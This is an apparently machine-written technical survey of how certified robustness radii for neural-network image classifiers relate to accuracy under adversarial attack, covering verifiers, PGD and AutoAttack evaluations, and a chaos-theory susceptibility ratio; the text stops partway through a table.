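# Does a certified robustness radius predict accuracy under attack?

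## What a certified radius guarantees and what accuracy under attack measures

A certified robustness radius is a distance around one input within which, by mathematical proof, no change to that input can alter a classifier's decision. Researchers measure accuracy under attack by running a program that searches for changes that fool the classifier on a set of test inputs, then counting how many inputs it still labels correctly. Both describe resistance to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes chosen to make a classifier err. Most of the research concerns neural networks that classify images, and papers often report the two numbers side by side. Whether the proven number predicts the measured one depends on how far apart they are and on what "predict" means.

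### Perturbations, norms and threat models

A neural network that classifies images computes a score, called a logit, for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. An attacker who can work out how the scores respond to each pixel can often give a wrong class the highest score with a change too slight for a person to notice. Random testing is a poor way to find such inputs because it doesn't search for failures directly, as an attacker does. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

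A norm measures the size of a change δ, the list of changes to the pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, which the attacker can concentrate on a few pixels or spread over many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculate that an ℓ2 limit of 1.0 allows a change of 255 steps to one pixel, 80 steps to each of ten pixels, or 8 steps to each of a thousand. An ℓ2 guarantee can therefore imply only a small ℓ∞ guarantee. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, point out that for their own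 certificates on images of 28 by 28 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 1.02 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.036, because small changes to all 784 pixels add up to a considerable ℓ2 length.

A norm and a maximum size ε define the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. This set is the core of the threat model, which according to Carlini and colleagues should also state the attacker's goal and knowledge. The usual assumption is the harshest one, that the attacker has the complete network and its parameters. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real attackers badly. They defend the limits because a precise set makes a claim of robustness falsifiable, and because a system that fails against tiny norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too. However, a system that withstands those tiny changes may still fail against a less restricted attacker.

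### Three distances and three accuracies

Fix a classifier f, an input x and a norm. The minimum adversarial distance d(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, so that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). This is the quantity everyone would like to have. Computing it exactly is an NP-complete problem, which is the reason *CNN-Cert* (2018) gives for settling for a lower bound. Researchers therefore approach it from two sides. A certified radius r(x) is a number for which someone has proved that no perturbation smaller than r(x) changes the decision. An attack distance a(x) is the size of the smallest decision-changing perturbation that an attack has actually found. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the same pair as a lower and an upper bound on the minimum distortion. The order of the three follows at once:

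r(x) ≤ d(x) ≤ a(x)

The left inequality, r(x) ≤ d(x), holds because the proof rules out any perturbation smaller than r(x) that changes the decision. The right inequality, d(x) ≤ a(x), holds because a(x) is the size of a perturbation that changes the decision, and d(x) is the size of the smallest one. If the attack finds nothing, a(x) counts as infinite, so the right inequality still holds but puts no finite upper bound on d(x).

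Papers define "certified radius" in different ways. For example, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the true distance and treats the provable number as a lower bound on it. Here the term always means the proven number.

The same ordering holds for whole test sets. Choose a size ε. Certified accuracy C is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof excludes every decision-changing perturbation up to size ε. True robust accuracy R is the share that it labels correctly and for which no such perturbation exists, whether or not anyone can prove it. Accuracy under attack A is the share that it still labels correctly after a stated attack with budget ε. Then

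C ≤ R ≤ A

because each group of inputs sits inside the next. An input with a proof has no adversarial perturbation within ε, so it belongs to the truly robust inputs. An input without any adversarial perturbation survives every attack, so it belongs to the survivors. The difference G = A − C is the slack, and it has two sources that a reader of a results table cannot tell apart: looseness in the proof (R − C) and weakness in the attack (A − R).

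The chains hold only if both sides use the same model, test inputs and threat model, and published comparisons sometimes don't meet this condition. Delattre and colleagues compare certificates for a noise-averaged classifier with results from an attack, but note that a proper evaluation would attack the averaged classifier directly and that their empirical figure is probably somewhat too high. Rounding errors in the program that computes a certificate can also, in principle, invalidate it. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, avoid this with arbitrary-precision arithmetic that always rounds outward.

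### How verifiers compute a radius

Exact verification removes the looseness in the proof but takes more computation. Most of these networks use the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) translates each ReLU whose input could have either sign into a few linear inequalities and a yes-or-no variable for whether the unit is on. A solver then searches the permitted set for an input that satisfies all the constraints and receives a wrong label. It either returns such an input or proves that none exists. For one classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, at an ℓ∞ size of 0.1, the solver found an adversarial input for 4.38% of the test images and proved the remaining 95.62% robust, so C and R are equal.

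The number of on-off combinations can grow exponentially with the number of undecided units. Tjeng and colleagues handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, partly because most of those units were always on or always off within the permitted set. When the solver runs out of time on an input, the evaluator has to decide how to count it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, gave the solver ten minutes per image, then tried a proof that takes less computation, and counted the image as attackable if both failed. This rule cannot overstate certified accuracy, but it makes the result depend on the computing budget.

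A check of this sort returns yes or no at one fixed ε. A binary search finds the radius by doubling or halving ε until the result changes, then narrowing the range that contains the change. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) describes this procedure for a faster, approximate check, and it works for any check of this sort.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes the least computation of these checks, about as much as running the network twice. Every pixel starts as an interval from its value minus ε to its value plus ε. At each linear layer with weights W and offsets b, the midpoints μ of the intervals become Wμ + b and their half-widths ρ become |W|ρ, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. At each ReLU layer, IBP applies the ReLU to both ends of every interval. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) gives a small example, y = 2 − ReLU(x₁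 + x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and so does y. A classifier's decision is safe if the lower end of the chosen class's logit interval exceeds the upper end of every other class's.

Another approach uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how fast a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Let g(x) be the logit of the chosen class minus the logit of one rival. This margin is positive, since the chosen class won. By the definition of L,

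g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖

and the right side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than g(x)/L. The smallest such ratio over all rivals is a certified radius, as Weng and colleagues prove. The difficulty lies in finding an L that is both valid and not absurdly large. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid one. For a standard 110-layer network that had not trained on noisy images, Delattre and colleagues computed a product of 2.34 × 10¹⁰, while a search for the steepest slope near actual inputs found about 235. A radius that rests on the product is then about a hundred million times smaller than one based on the local slope, although the local figure is an estimate and proves nothing.

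How far the layer-by-layer bound exceeds the network's true global constant depends heavily on training. In experiments by Tsuzuku and colleagues, the bound was 39.9 times their estimate of that constant after ordinary training, and 1.42 times after training that included the bound in its objective.

Randomized smoothing sidesteps the network's internals and certifies a different classifier. Starting from a base network, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, lets the base network label each copy, and outputs the most frequent label. Suppose that the winning label has probability p under this noise, with p above one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that the majority vote cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

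R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and the radius about 1.16. If p falls to 0.9 the radius shrinks to 0.64, and at p = 0.5 it is zero.

The proof relies on the most fragile base classifier among all those that give the winning label with probability p when noise is added to the input. This classifier splits the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's direction. When the attacker shifts the input by δ, it keeps the winning label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). No larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone. A real base network seldom has such a boundary, so the smoothed classifier's label may hold beyond this radius. Because p cannot be computed exactly, Cohen and colleagues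 estimated a lower limit for it from 100,000 noisy copies and accepted a 0.1% risk that a reported radius is too large. The finite number of copies also limits how large a certified radius can be.

### A constant network with a small certificate

How far a sound proof can fall short of the truth is visible in a network with one input and two ReLUs:

f(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

A positive output means class 1 and a negative output means class 2. The two ReLUs cancel, so the output is 0.5 for every x. No perturbation changes the decision, so the minimum adversarial distance is infinite. Around x = 0, IBP bounds the input between −ε and ε and each ReLU between 0 and ε. Interval subtraction takes the worst case of each term separately, so the bounds are −ε and ε for the difference and 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε for the output. The lower bound on the output stays positive until ε reaches 0.5, so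 IBP certifies a radius of only 0.5.

The loss occurs because interval arithmetic ignores that both terms depend on the same x. *ReluDiff* (2020) gives a simpler example. For x between −1 and 1, 2.1x − 2x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, but interval subtraction gives −4.1 to 4.1.

The Lipschitz method does worse than IBP on the constant network. Each ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the rule for sums adds these to 2, and dividing the margin of 0.5 by 2 gives a radius of 0.25. An exact solver accounts for the shared input and certifies any radius. The same function thus has a certified radius of 0.25, 0.5 or infinity, depending on the verifier. Rewriting the function can also change the radius, even with the same verifier. In 0.5 + k·ReLU(x) − k·ReLU(x), the terms still cancel for every k, but the IBP radius becomes 0.5/k. With k = 100 it is 0.005, although the network's output is unchanged.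 A certified radius therefore depends on both the network and the method of proof, and two networks that make identical decisions can have radii that differ by any factor.

### What attacks measure

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established it as both a test and a training tool. PGD tries to raise the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. It starts at the input or at a random point near it, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, and takes a step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leads outside the permitted set, the attack moves the point back to the nearest permitted one. It repeats this procedure, often a hundred times or more and from several starting points. Adversarial training runs such an attack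 during training and teaches the network the right label for the attacked inputs, but it does not prove that the network is robust. Certified training instead lowers a provable bound on the loss, so that a verifier can later prove robustness.

Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs from different starting points end at very similar loss values, and conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. They also acknowledged that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst case. Gowal and colleagues give an example in which PGD missed it. Their network still classified an image of an eight correctly after 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts, with perturbations limited to an ℓ∞ size of 0.1, but an exhaustive search of the same set of allowed perturbations found a version that the network classified as a two.

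Gradient masking occurs when an attack fails because of how the network computes its scores, although adversarial inputs lie nearby. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a simple example, using a published network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The network's logits were so large that the computed gradient was zero at nearly every pixel, which left PGD with almost no gradient to follow and made the network look robust. Dividing all logits by a constant changes no decision, but PGD broke the network far more often afterwards. Rescaling can therefore raise accuracy under attack without changing any decision, just as the factor k in the constant network can lower the certificate without changing any decision.

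Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a suite with fixed settings, to make the measurement less dependent on any one attack. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size and use different loss functions, one of which ignores the scale of the logits. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the network. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 published models. For nearly all of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than 10%. AutoAttack is still a common benchmark, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it for its fixed settings and the variety of its attacks. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test, and it does not guarantee a low A − R, which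 still depends on how strong the attack is.

### Four meanings of "predict"

A certified accuracy of 60% at size ε guarantees at least 60% accuracy on the same test set under any attack within the threat model. This lower bound is a theorem, apart from the small risk of error in smoothing, but it doesn't indicate how far above 60% the result will be. The bound also depends on the labels, since a radius on its own can protect a wrong answer.

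Another question is whether, within a single model, inputs with larger certified radii withstand larger attacks. A very loose method can still be useful here. If the Lipschitz certificate divides every margin by the same global constant, the radii have the same order as the margins, even if the constant is a million times too large. In smoothing with a fixed σ, the radii likewise have the same order as the probabilities p. An experiment on this question therefore tests whether margins or noise votes increase with the true distances.

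Ranking models is harder because slack can vary from one model to the next. If the certified accuracy of model 1 exceeds the accuracy under attack of model 2, then R₁ ≥ C₁ > A₂ ≥ R₂, so model 1 is more robust on that test set and at that ε. The same reasoning applies to distances. The network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained for certification had a median certified radius of 1.02, while an attack on its ordinarily trained counterpart succeeded at a median distance of 0.97. Tighter proofs or stronger attacks could not reverse this order. When the intervals from C to A overlap, as they usually do between serious competitors, the bounds don't determine the ranking, and it remains an empirical question.

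Certified radius can correlate strongly with accuracy under attack across a set of models and still fail to identify the best one. If an evaluation includes forty weak models and three strong ones, the difference between the two groups can push the correlation above 0.95 even if ranking by certified radius reverses the order of the three strong models.

It may seem that a guaranteed floor must produce at least some positive correlation between models. It need not. Since A = C + G, the covariance between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy across a collection of models is

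Cov(A, C) = Var(C) + Cov(G, C)

The correlation between certified accuracy C and accuracy under attack has the same sign as their covariance. That covariance is Var(C) + Cov(G, C), where G is the slack, meaning accuracy under attack minus certified accuracy. Var(C) is positive whenever the models differ in certified accuracy, so the correlation is negative only if slack shrinks, on average, by more than one percentage point for each point of certified accuracy gained. Suppose three models have certified accuracies of 10%, 30% and 50% and accuracies under attack of 70%, 65% and 60%. Each model's accuracy under attack is above its certified accuracy, which is consistent with the guarantee. The slack is 60, 35 and 10 points, so Var(C) is about 267, Cov(G, C) is about −333, and their sum is about −67. The correlation is −1, and the model with the highest certified accuracy has the lowest accuracy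 under attack.

The identity also shows when certified accuracy can be trusted to rank models by accuracy under attack. The size of Cov(G, C) cannot exceed the product of the standard deviations of G and C, so if slack varies less across the models than certified accuracy does, the correlation must be positive, and if slack is nearly constant, the correlation is close to 1. Models that all come from similar certified training may well meet this condition, but a mixed collection is unlikely to. Gowal and colleagues found that networks trained on the IBP bound adapt until that loose bound becomes tight, so they combine high certified accuracy with little slack, whereas adversarially trained models can have much robustness that no verifier can prove. Pooling the two kinds makes Cov(G, C) strongly negative, and the sign of the correlation then depends on how much accuracy under attack a network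 loses in becoming provable.

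## Verified and attacked distances compared on the same inputs

On small networks, an exact solver can compute the true robust accuracy R, or the minimum adversarial distance of each image. Researchers can then tell how much of the gap between verified and attacked results comes from the proof and how much from the attack.

### How the exact solver decides an image

The mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues first bounds the input z of every ReLU between a lower limit l and an upper limit u that hold for all permitted perturbations. These limits show which units are always on (l ≥ 0) or always off (u ≤ 0). For every other unit, with output y, the yes-or-no variable is a number a that must be 0 or 1, and it enters four inequalities:

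y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

When a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. When a = 1, the second and fourth force y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The two cases reproduce the ReLU exactly, so every solution corresponds to something the network computes.

The solver can decide whether an image is vulnerable to perturbations up to a fixed size. It can also find the minimum adversarial distance by minimising the size of the perturbation. Most of the speed comes from tight bounds l and u on z. The method first computes rough bounds by interval arithmetic, then computes tighter ones only where the sign of z is still undetermined. It also drops any wrong class that provably cannot get the highest score.

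The solver's running time depends heavily on how the network was trained. For two MNIST networks with the same architecture and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, it took 3.5 seconds per image on the one trained for certification and 136 seconds on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network had an average of 546 undecided ReLUs, compared with 121 for the other. With a limit of 20 minutes per image, Tjeng and colleagues could only narrow the adversarially trained network's error to between 4.21% and 7.21%. Exact answers therefore exist mainly for very small networks and for networks whose training made proofs easy, and these may not be typical.

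### How close PGD comes to the exact answer

Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and the solver on the same test images for a small convolutional network, trained for certification separately at four ℓ∞ limits. They also listed the best certificate that anyone had published for each. Converted from error rates to accuracies, their results are:

| ℓ∞ limit | Best earlier certificate | Exact accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
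|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% |
| 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% |
| 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% |
| 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |

At a perturbation size of 0.1, certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD differ by 1.7 percentage points, nearly all because the proof is loose. At 0.4 they differ by 23.3 points, of which 13.5 come from the loose proof and 9.8 from adversarial examples that PGD fails to find. On these networks, PGD therefore gives an almost exact estimate of robustness to small perturbations but clearly overestimates robustness to large ones.

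Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by their minimum adversarial distance and ran PGD once on each from a random starting point. PGD nearly always succeeded when the distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the limit ε. They argue that PGD succeeds only if it starts at a point from which the gradient leads to an adversarial input, and that such points are scarce when adversarial inputs occupy only the edge of the permitted set. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that many minimum distances fall just below ε, which would make it look robust under PGD at ε when it is not.

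In the same experiments, the earlier, loose certificate gave the slightly less robust of two networks the higher certified accuracy. At a limit of 0.3, it certified 58.0% for a larger convolutional network and 65.0% for the smaller one in the table. The solver gave about 75.8% for the larger network and 74.2% for the smaller. Accuracy under PGD was also higher for the larger network, at 80.3% compared with 77.3%.

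### A gap that varies from network to network

The fast verifiers avoid the on-off choice by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. The four inequalities then reduce to y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which describe a triangle around the ReLU's bent line. This linear relaxation is far easier to solve, but it allows combinations of values that the network cannot produce, so its radii are too small. On small MNIST networks with ordinary training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best such ℓ∞ radius was less than half the true distance on average.

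In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that a large family of verifiers can do no better than the tightest relaxation that treats each layer separately. They computed that optimum, which took more than 22 years of processor time. For ten test images per network, they used binary search to find the largest ℓ∞ radius that the relaxation could certify and the smallest at which a PGD attack succeeded. On MNIST, the PGD radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained for certification. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius for all of them. For untrained networks with random weights, it was 2 to 3 times the certified radius.

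If the PGD distance were always the same multiple of the certified distance, both would rank networks in the same order. If the multiple can be anywhere between 1.5 and 5, a certified distance of 0.03 could correspond to a PGD distance anywhere from 0.045 to 0.15. The network with the larger certified distance is then guaranteed to have the larger PGD distance only if its certified distance is more than 5/1.5, or about 3.3, times the other's, and few serious competitors differ by that much.

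Mean certified distance and mean PGD distance rank two of the adversarially trained MNIST networks in opposite order. The network with two hidden layers of 100 units had a certified distance of 0.044 and a PGD distance of 0.081. The network with nine hidden layers of 500 units had a certified distance of 0.029 and a PGD distance of 0.129. Each network's true mean distance lies between its two figures, and these ranges overlap, so the figures don't establish which network is more robust.

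Rank correlations calculated from the means that Salman and colleagues published show how well the two orders agree. A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other and about 0 when they are unrelated. On MNIST, the correlation between the best certified distance and the PGD distance is 0.96 for the seven networks trained for certification, 0.70 for the ten adversarially trained ones, 0.27 for the ten with ordinary training and 0.94 for all 27 together. The pooled figure is high mostly because both measures easily separate ordinary networks from robust ones. With ten images per network these values are rough, but the order of the three groups fits the covariance argument, because the factor varies least among the networks trained for certification.

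### Changing only the verifier

Later verifiers have shown how much of the gap came from loose proofs. Chiu and Zhang (2023), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, applied a semidefinite relaxation to the networks of Salman and colleagues. This kind of relaxation also tracks products of pairs of unit values, so it retains some of the dependence between units that the triangles discard. For an adversarially trained network under ℓ2 attacks, PGD left an accuracy of 77.4%. The linear relaxation certified 20.9%, a leading verifier that also splits the problem into cases certified 67.2%, and the new method certified 76.2%. The true figure therefore lies between 76.2% and 77.4%. At least 55.3 points of the original 56.5-point gap came from looseness in the proof, and PGD overestimated the true accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

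Semidefinite methods are usually too slow for larger networks. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines them with bound propagation, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and carries the lines through the network. Standard bound propagation handles an ℓ2 limit badly because it places the ball of permitted inputs inside a box before drawing the lines. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, or about 55 times for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of the lines but calculates their offsets from the ball itself, which adds one parameter per layer. For a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero, this replaces an ℓ1 norm in the offset with an ℓ2 norm, shrinking the offset by a factor of up to √n.

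Chiu and colleagues tested several verifiers on the same 200 images. Five of their CIFAR-10 networks share an ℓ2 perturbation limit of 24/255, so their accuracies can be compared. In the table, α-CROWN is a standard bound-propagation verifier, and the Lipschitz column uses the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

| Network | PGD accuracy | SDP-CROWN | Lipschitz product | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
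| CNN-B | 59.5% | 49.5% | 33% | 0% |
| CNN-A | 55.5% | 49% | 39% | 7.5% |
| ConvSmall | 52.5% | 43.5% | 33% | 6% |
| ConvDeep | 50.5% | 46% | 39.5% | 22.5% |
| CNN-C | 47% | 42.5% | 36.5% | 24.5% |

Across the five networks, the rank correlation between certified accuracy and PGD accuracy is 0.9 for SDP-CROWN, about −0.4 for the Lipschitz product and −0.9 for α-CROWN. The networks, images and attack are the same in each case, so the choice of verifier alone determines whether certified accuracy predicts the ranking well or nearly reverses it. Five networks are too few to estimate a typical correlation, and Chiu and colleagues trained all of them to have small Lipschitz constants. The reversal still shows that a correlation between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack means little unless the verifier is named.

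Tighter proofs can also show that one network is more robust than another. SDP-CROWN certifies 49.5% of the images for CNN-B and 49% for CNN-A, both above the 47% that CNN-C classifies correctly under PGD. CNN-A and CNN-B are therefore more robust than CNN-C on these images, and a stronger attack could not reverse that ranking. The other eight pairs cannot be ranked from these results because their intervals between certified and PGD accuracy overlap.

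Changing the network can have the same effect as changing the verifier. Tjeng and colleagues took an MNIST network with one hidden layer and set its smallest weights to zero, 80% of them in the first layer and 25% in the second. Certified accuracy at radius 0.1 rose from 69.2% to 81.7%, mainly because the solver ran out of time on 3% of the images instead of 16%. The share of images with a known adversarial input rose slightly, from 14.4% to 15.0%. The sparser network was much easier to verify, but these figures give no evidence that it was harder to attack.

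### When the attack gives the wrong order

So far the attack has been the more reliable measure, but Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, found cases where verification was more reliable. The units of a binarized network output only 0 or 1, and its weights are −1, 0 or 1. They translated such networks into logical statements and built a solver that decides them exactly, usually within a fraction of a second per image. Binarized networks need no decimal arithmetic between layers, so the result also avoids the rounding errors that can undermine exact verification of ordinary networks.

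Each architecture was trained against a weaker and a stronger version of PGD, and both resulting networks were tested at the same limits. For the larger MNIST architecture at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, stronger training lowered accuracy under PGD from 95.5% to 94.8% but raised exact accuracy from 91.7% to 93.7%. At 0.2, PGD accuracy was nearly the same after weaker and stronger training (92.6% and 92.2%), but exact accuracy rose from 75.4% to 88.6%. At the smallest limit tested, stronger training lowered PGD accuracy and raised exact accuracy for three of the four architectures. For the fourth, the smaller CIFAR-10 network, PGD accuracy also rose slightly.

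The verifier is exact, so the gap between the verified and attacked results here comes entirely from weakness in the attack, and PGD ranked the networks wrongly. The likely cause is the gradient. A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so PGD has to use the slope of a smooth substitute curve, which works better for some networks than for others. Jia and Rinard saw this directly on CIFAR-10 when they changed the curve used in training and attack. When they replaced a fixed curve with one adjusted during training, PGD accuracy barely changed, from 25.0% to 24.7%, while exact accuracy rose from 14.7% to 20.1%.

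Each of these results comes from a single training run, so differences of one or two points could disappear on repetition, but a 13-point difference in exact accuracy is much less likely to. Binarized networks are also unusually hard to attack with gradients, and gradient-free attacks might have found many of the inputs that PGD missed. Still, when a certificate and an attack give conflicting results for two networks, that alone does not show that the certificate is at fault.

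### Ordering the inputs of one network

Predicting which images will withstand larger attacks is easier within a single network, since the network and the method stay fixed. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) studies this task with PROVERO, a tool that needs only the network's outputs. PROVERO draws random perturbations up to a given size and tests statistically whether fewer than one in a thousand change the decision. The largest size that passes is the image's adversarial hardness.

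Adversarial hardness does not certify a radius, because adversarial inputs can still exist when their share is below one in a thousand. No adversarial inputs lie within the minimum adversarial distance, so hardness should be at least that distance, apart from sampling error and the tolerance of the test. It can be much larger when adversarial inputs are rare. Baluta and colleagues illustrate the difference with a sketch of two classifiers. The first has its nearest adversarial input farther away, but a greater share of its nearby inputs is adversarial. Hardness can therefore be higher for the second classifier, even though a perfect attacker would break it with a smaller change.

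In practice, the correlation between hardness and the PGD distance averaged 0.858 over 38 networks, 33 for MNIST and 5 for the large photograph collection ImageNet. The average was 0.844 with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation. Random sampling therefore produced much the same ordering as attacks with full access to the network.

But each correlation is based on only 25 images. For a single network with a correlation of 0.858, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.94. The correlations also vary widely, from 0.58 to 0.98 for PGD and from 0.39 to 0.99 for Carlini-Wagner. Baluta and colleagues report that all the correlations are significant at the 1% level, but with 25 images that requires a correlation of about 0.51, and three of the Carlini-Wagner correlations are lower. The lowest, 0.39, is for a network trained to be certifiable.

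Baluta and colleagues suggest using hardness to compare the robustness of two networks. Their correlations don't support this use, because each is calculated across images on a single network. Hardness could be twice the PGD distance for every image on one network and five times the PGD distance for every image on another. Both correlations would then be perfect, but comparing the networks by hardness could still identify the wrong one as more robust.

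Within one network, certified radii also help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* reports certification of four small traffic-sign classifiers' predictions without using the labels. In its worked example, a classifier starts with about 90% correct and 8% wrong answers. Accepting only predictions with at least a small certified margin leaves about 80% correct and 2% wrong, which removes three quarters of the errors and a ninth of the correct answers. Wrong answers therefore tend to have small radii, at least on ordinary test images. Franco, Lorenz and colleagues also prove that this does not hold far from the training data, where a ReLU network's decisions become certifiable even for images that belong to none of its classes.

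## The susceptibility ratio and its correlation of −0.91 with accuracy under attack

*Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (Kent, 2022) proposes the susceptibility ratio, the factor by which a network enlarges an adversarial perturbation between its input and its output. In Kent's experiments, the ratio had a correlation of −0.911 with accuracy under attack, so networks that enlarged perturbations more tended to be less accurate. The ratio gives no guarantee for any input, but computing it takes only a few gradient steps per image, and Kent uses it to estimate a robustness radius for large networks that would take too much computation to certify.

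### Layers as steps in time

Chaos theory studies systems in which small initial differences grow into large ones. A double pendulum is a standard example: after two releases from almost the same position, its movements soon differ completely. A simple model of the distance between two such trajectories after time t is

distance(t) ≈ distance(0) · e^(λt)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. A positive λ means that the trajectories separate. A negative λ means that they converge, as happens with an oscillator that friction always brings to rest.

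Kent applies the same model to a neural network, with depth in place of time. The input is the starting state, each layer moves the state forward by one step, and the output is the state after L layers. An image and its attacked copy follow two trajectories, and their distance at the output should be about e^(λL) times their distance at the input, a factor called the susceptibility ratio. In an example with 32 images and an 18-layer network, distances grew by a factor of about 747, so λ is ln(747)/18, or about 0.37 per layer.

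Prabhu, Desai and Whaley had already used Lyapunov exponents to tell adversarial inputs from ordinary ones in *On Lyapunov exponents and adversarial perturbation* (2018). Kent considers this unreliable because one input's exponent is meaningful only when compared with those of similar inputs, and tampering with an image does not necessarily make it more sensitive. The susceptibility ratio therefore describes networks rather than individual inputs.

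Strictly, a Lyapunov exponent is a limit over infinite time, but a network has a finite number of layers. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) therefore uses a finite-time exponent. This is the logarithm of the largest factor by which k layers can stretch an infinitesimal change, divided by k. Kent's ratio instead uses a perturbation of finite size, produced by an attack that may miss the direction of greatest stretching.

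### How the ratio is measured

For a network h, an input x and a perturbation δ, the ratio is

ψ = |h(x + δ) − h(x)| / |δ|

Here |v| is the root-mean-square size of a list of n numbers, which equals its Euclidean length divided by √n. An image contains far more numbers than the network's output, so the ratio is much larger than it would be with Euclidean lengths. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for these networks, and 101 output classes, it is larger by a factor of √(150,528/101), or about 39. A ratio of 781 would be about 20 in Euclidean terms. The factor is the same for all networks with the same input and output sizes, so it does not affect comparisons between them.

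To find δ, Kent runs five gradient steps with a step size of 0.01 to increase the distance between the two outputs, rescaling δ to a fixed radius r after each step. The attack therefore favors large changes in the output, whether or not they cause errors. Suppose that there are only two classes, with logits of 2 for the right class and 1 for the wrong one, and that the attacker can change them either to 5 and 1 or to 1.4 and 1.6. The attack favors the first change because it is much larger, although only the second produces an error.

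The score for a whole network, Ψ, is the geometric mean of ψ over many images and several radii. A geometric mean averages logarithms, so a few extreme values cannot dominate it. For example, the geometric mean of 100 and 10,000 is 1,000, while their arithmetic mean is 5,050. Pooling radii makes sense only if ψ hardly depends on the radius, and Kent found that ψ stayed fairly stable when the radius changed by three orders of magnitude.

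The experiments used Food-101, a dataset of photographs of 101 kinds of food. Five of the networks were ResNets with 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers. ResNets are a standard design in which connections skip over groups of layers. The others were simpler convolutional networks that Kent built to vary depth and width separately, with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 layers and 32, 64, 128 or 256 channels (feature maps per layer). Kent gave every network 50 passes of ordinary training and attacked only test images that all the trained networks classified correctly. Kent also measured untrained copies of the custom networks on random noise.

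### Depth, training and the size of Ψ

The table gives the lowest and highest Ψ among the four widths at each depth.

| Layers | Untrained, on random noise | Trained, on food photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52–0.75 | 577–610 |
| 4 | 0.61–1.02 | 1,470–1,696 |
| 8 | 1.28–2.79 | 2,144–2,537 |
| 16 | 7.12–15.49 | 2,361–2,846 |
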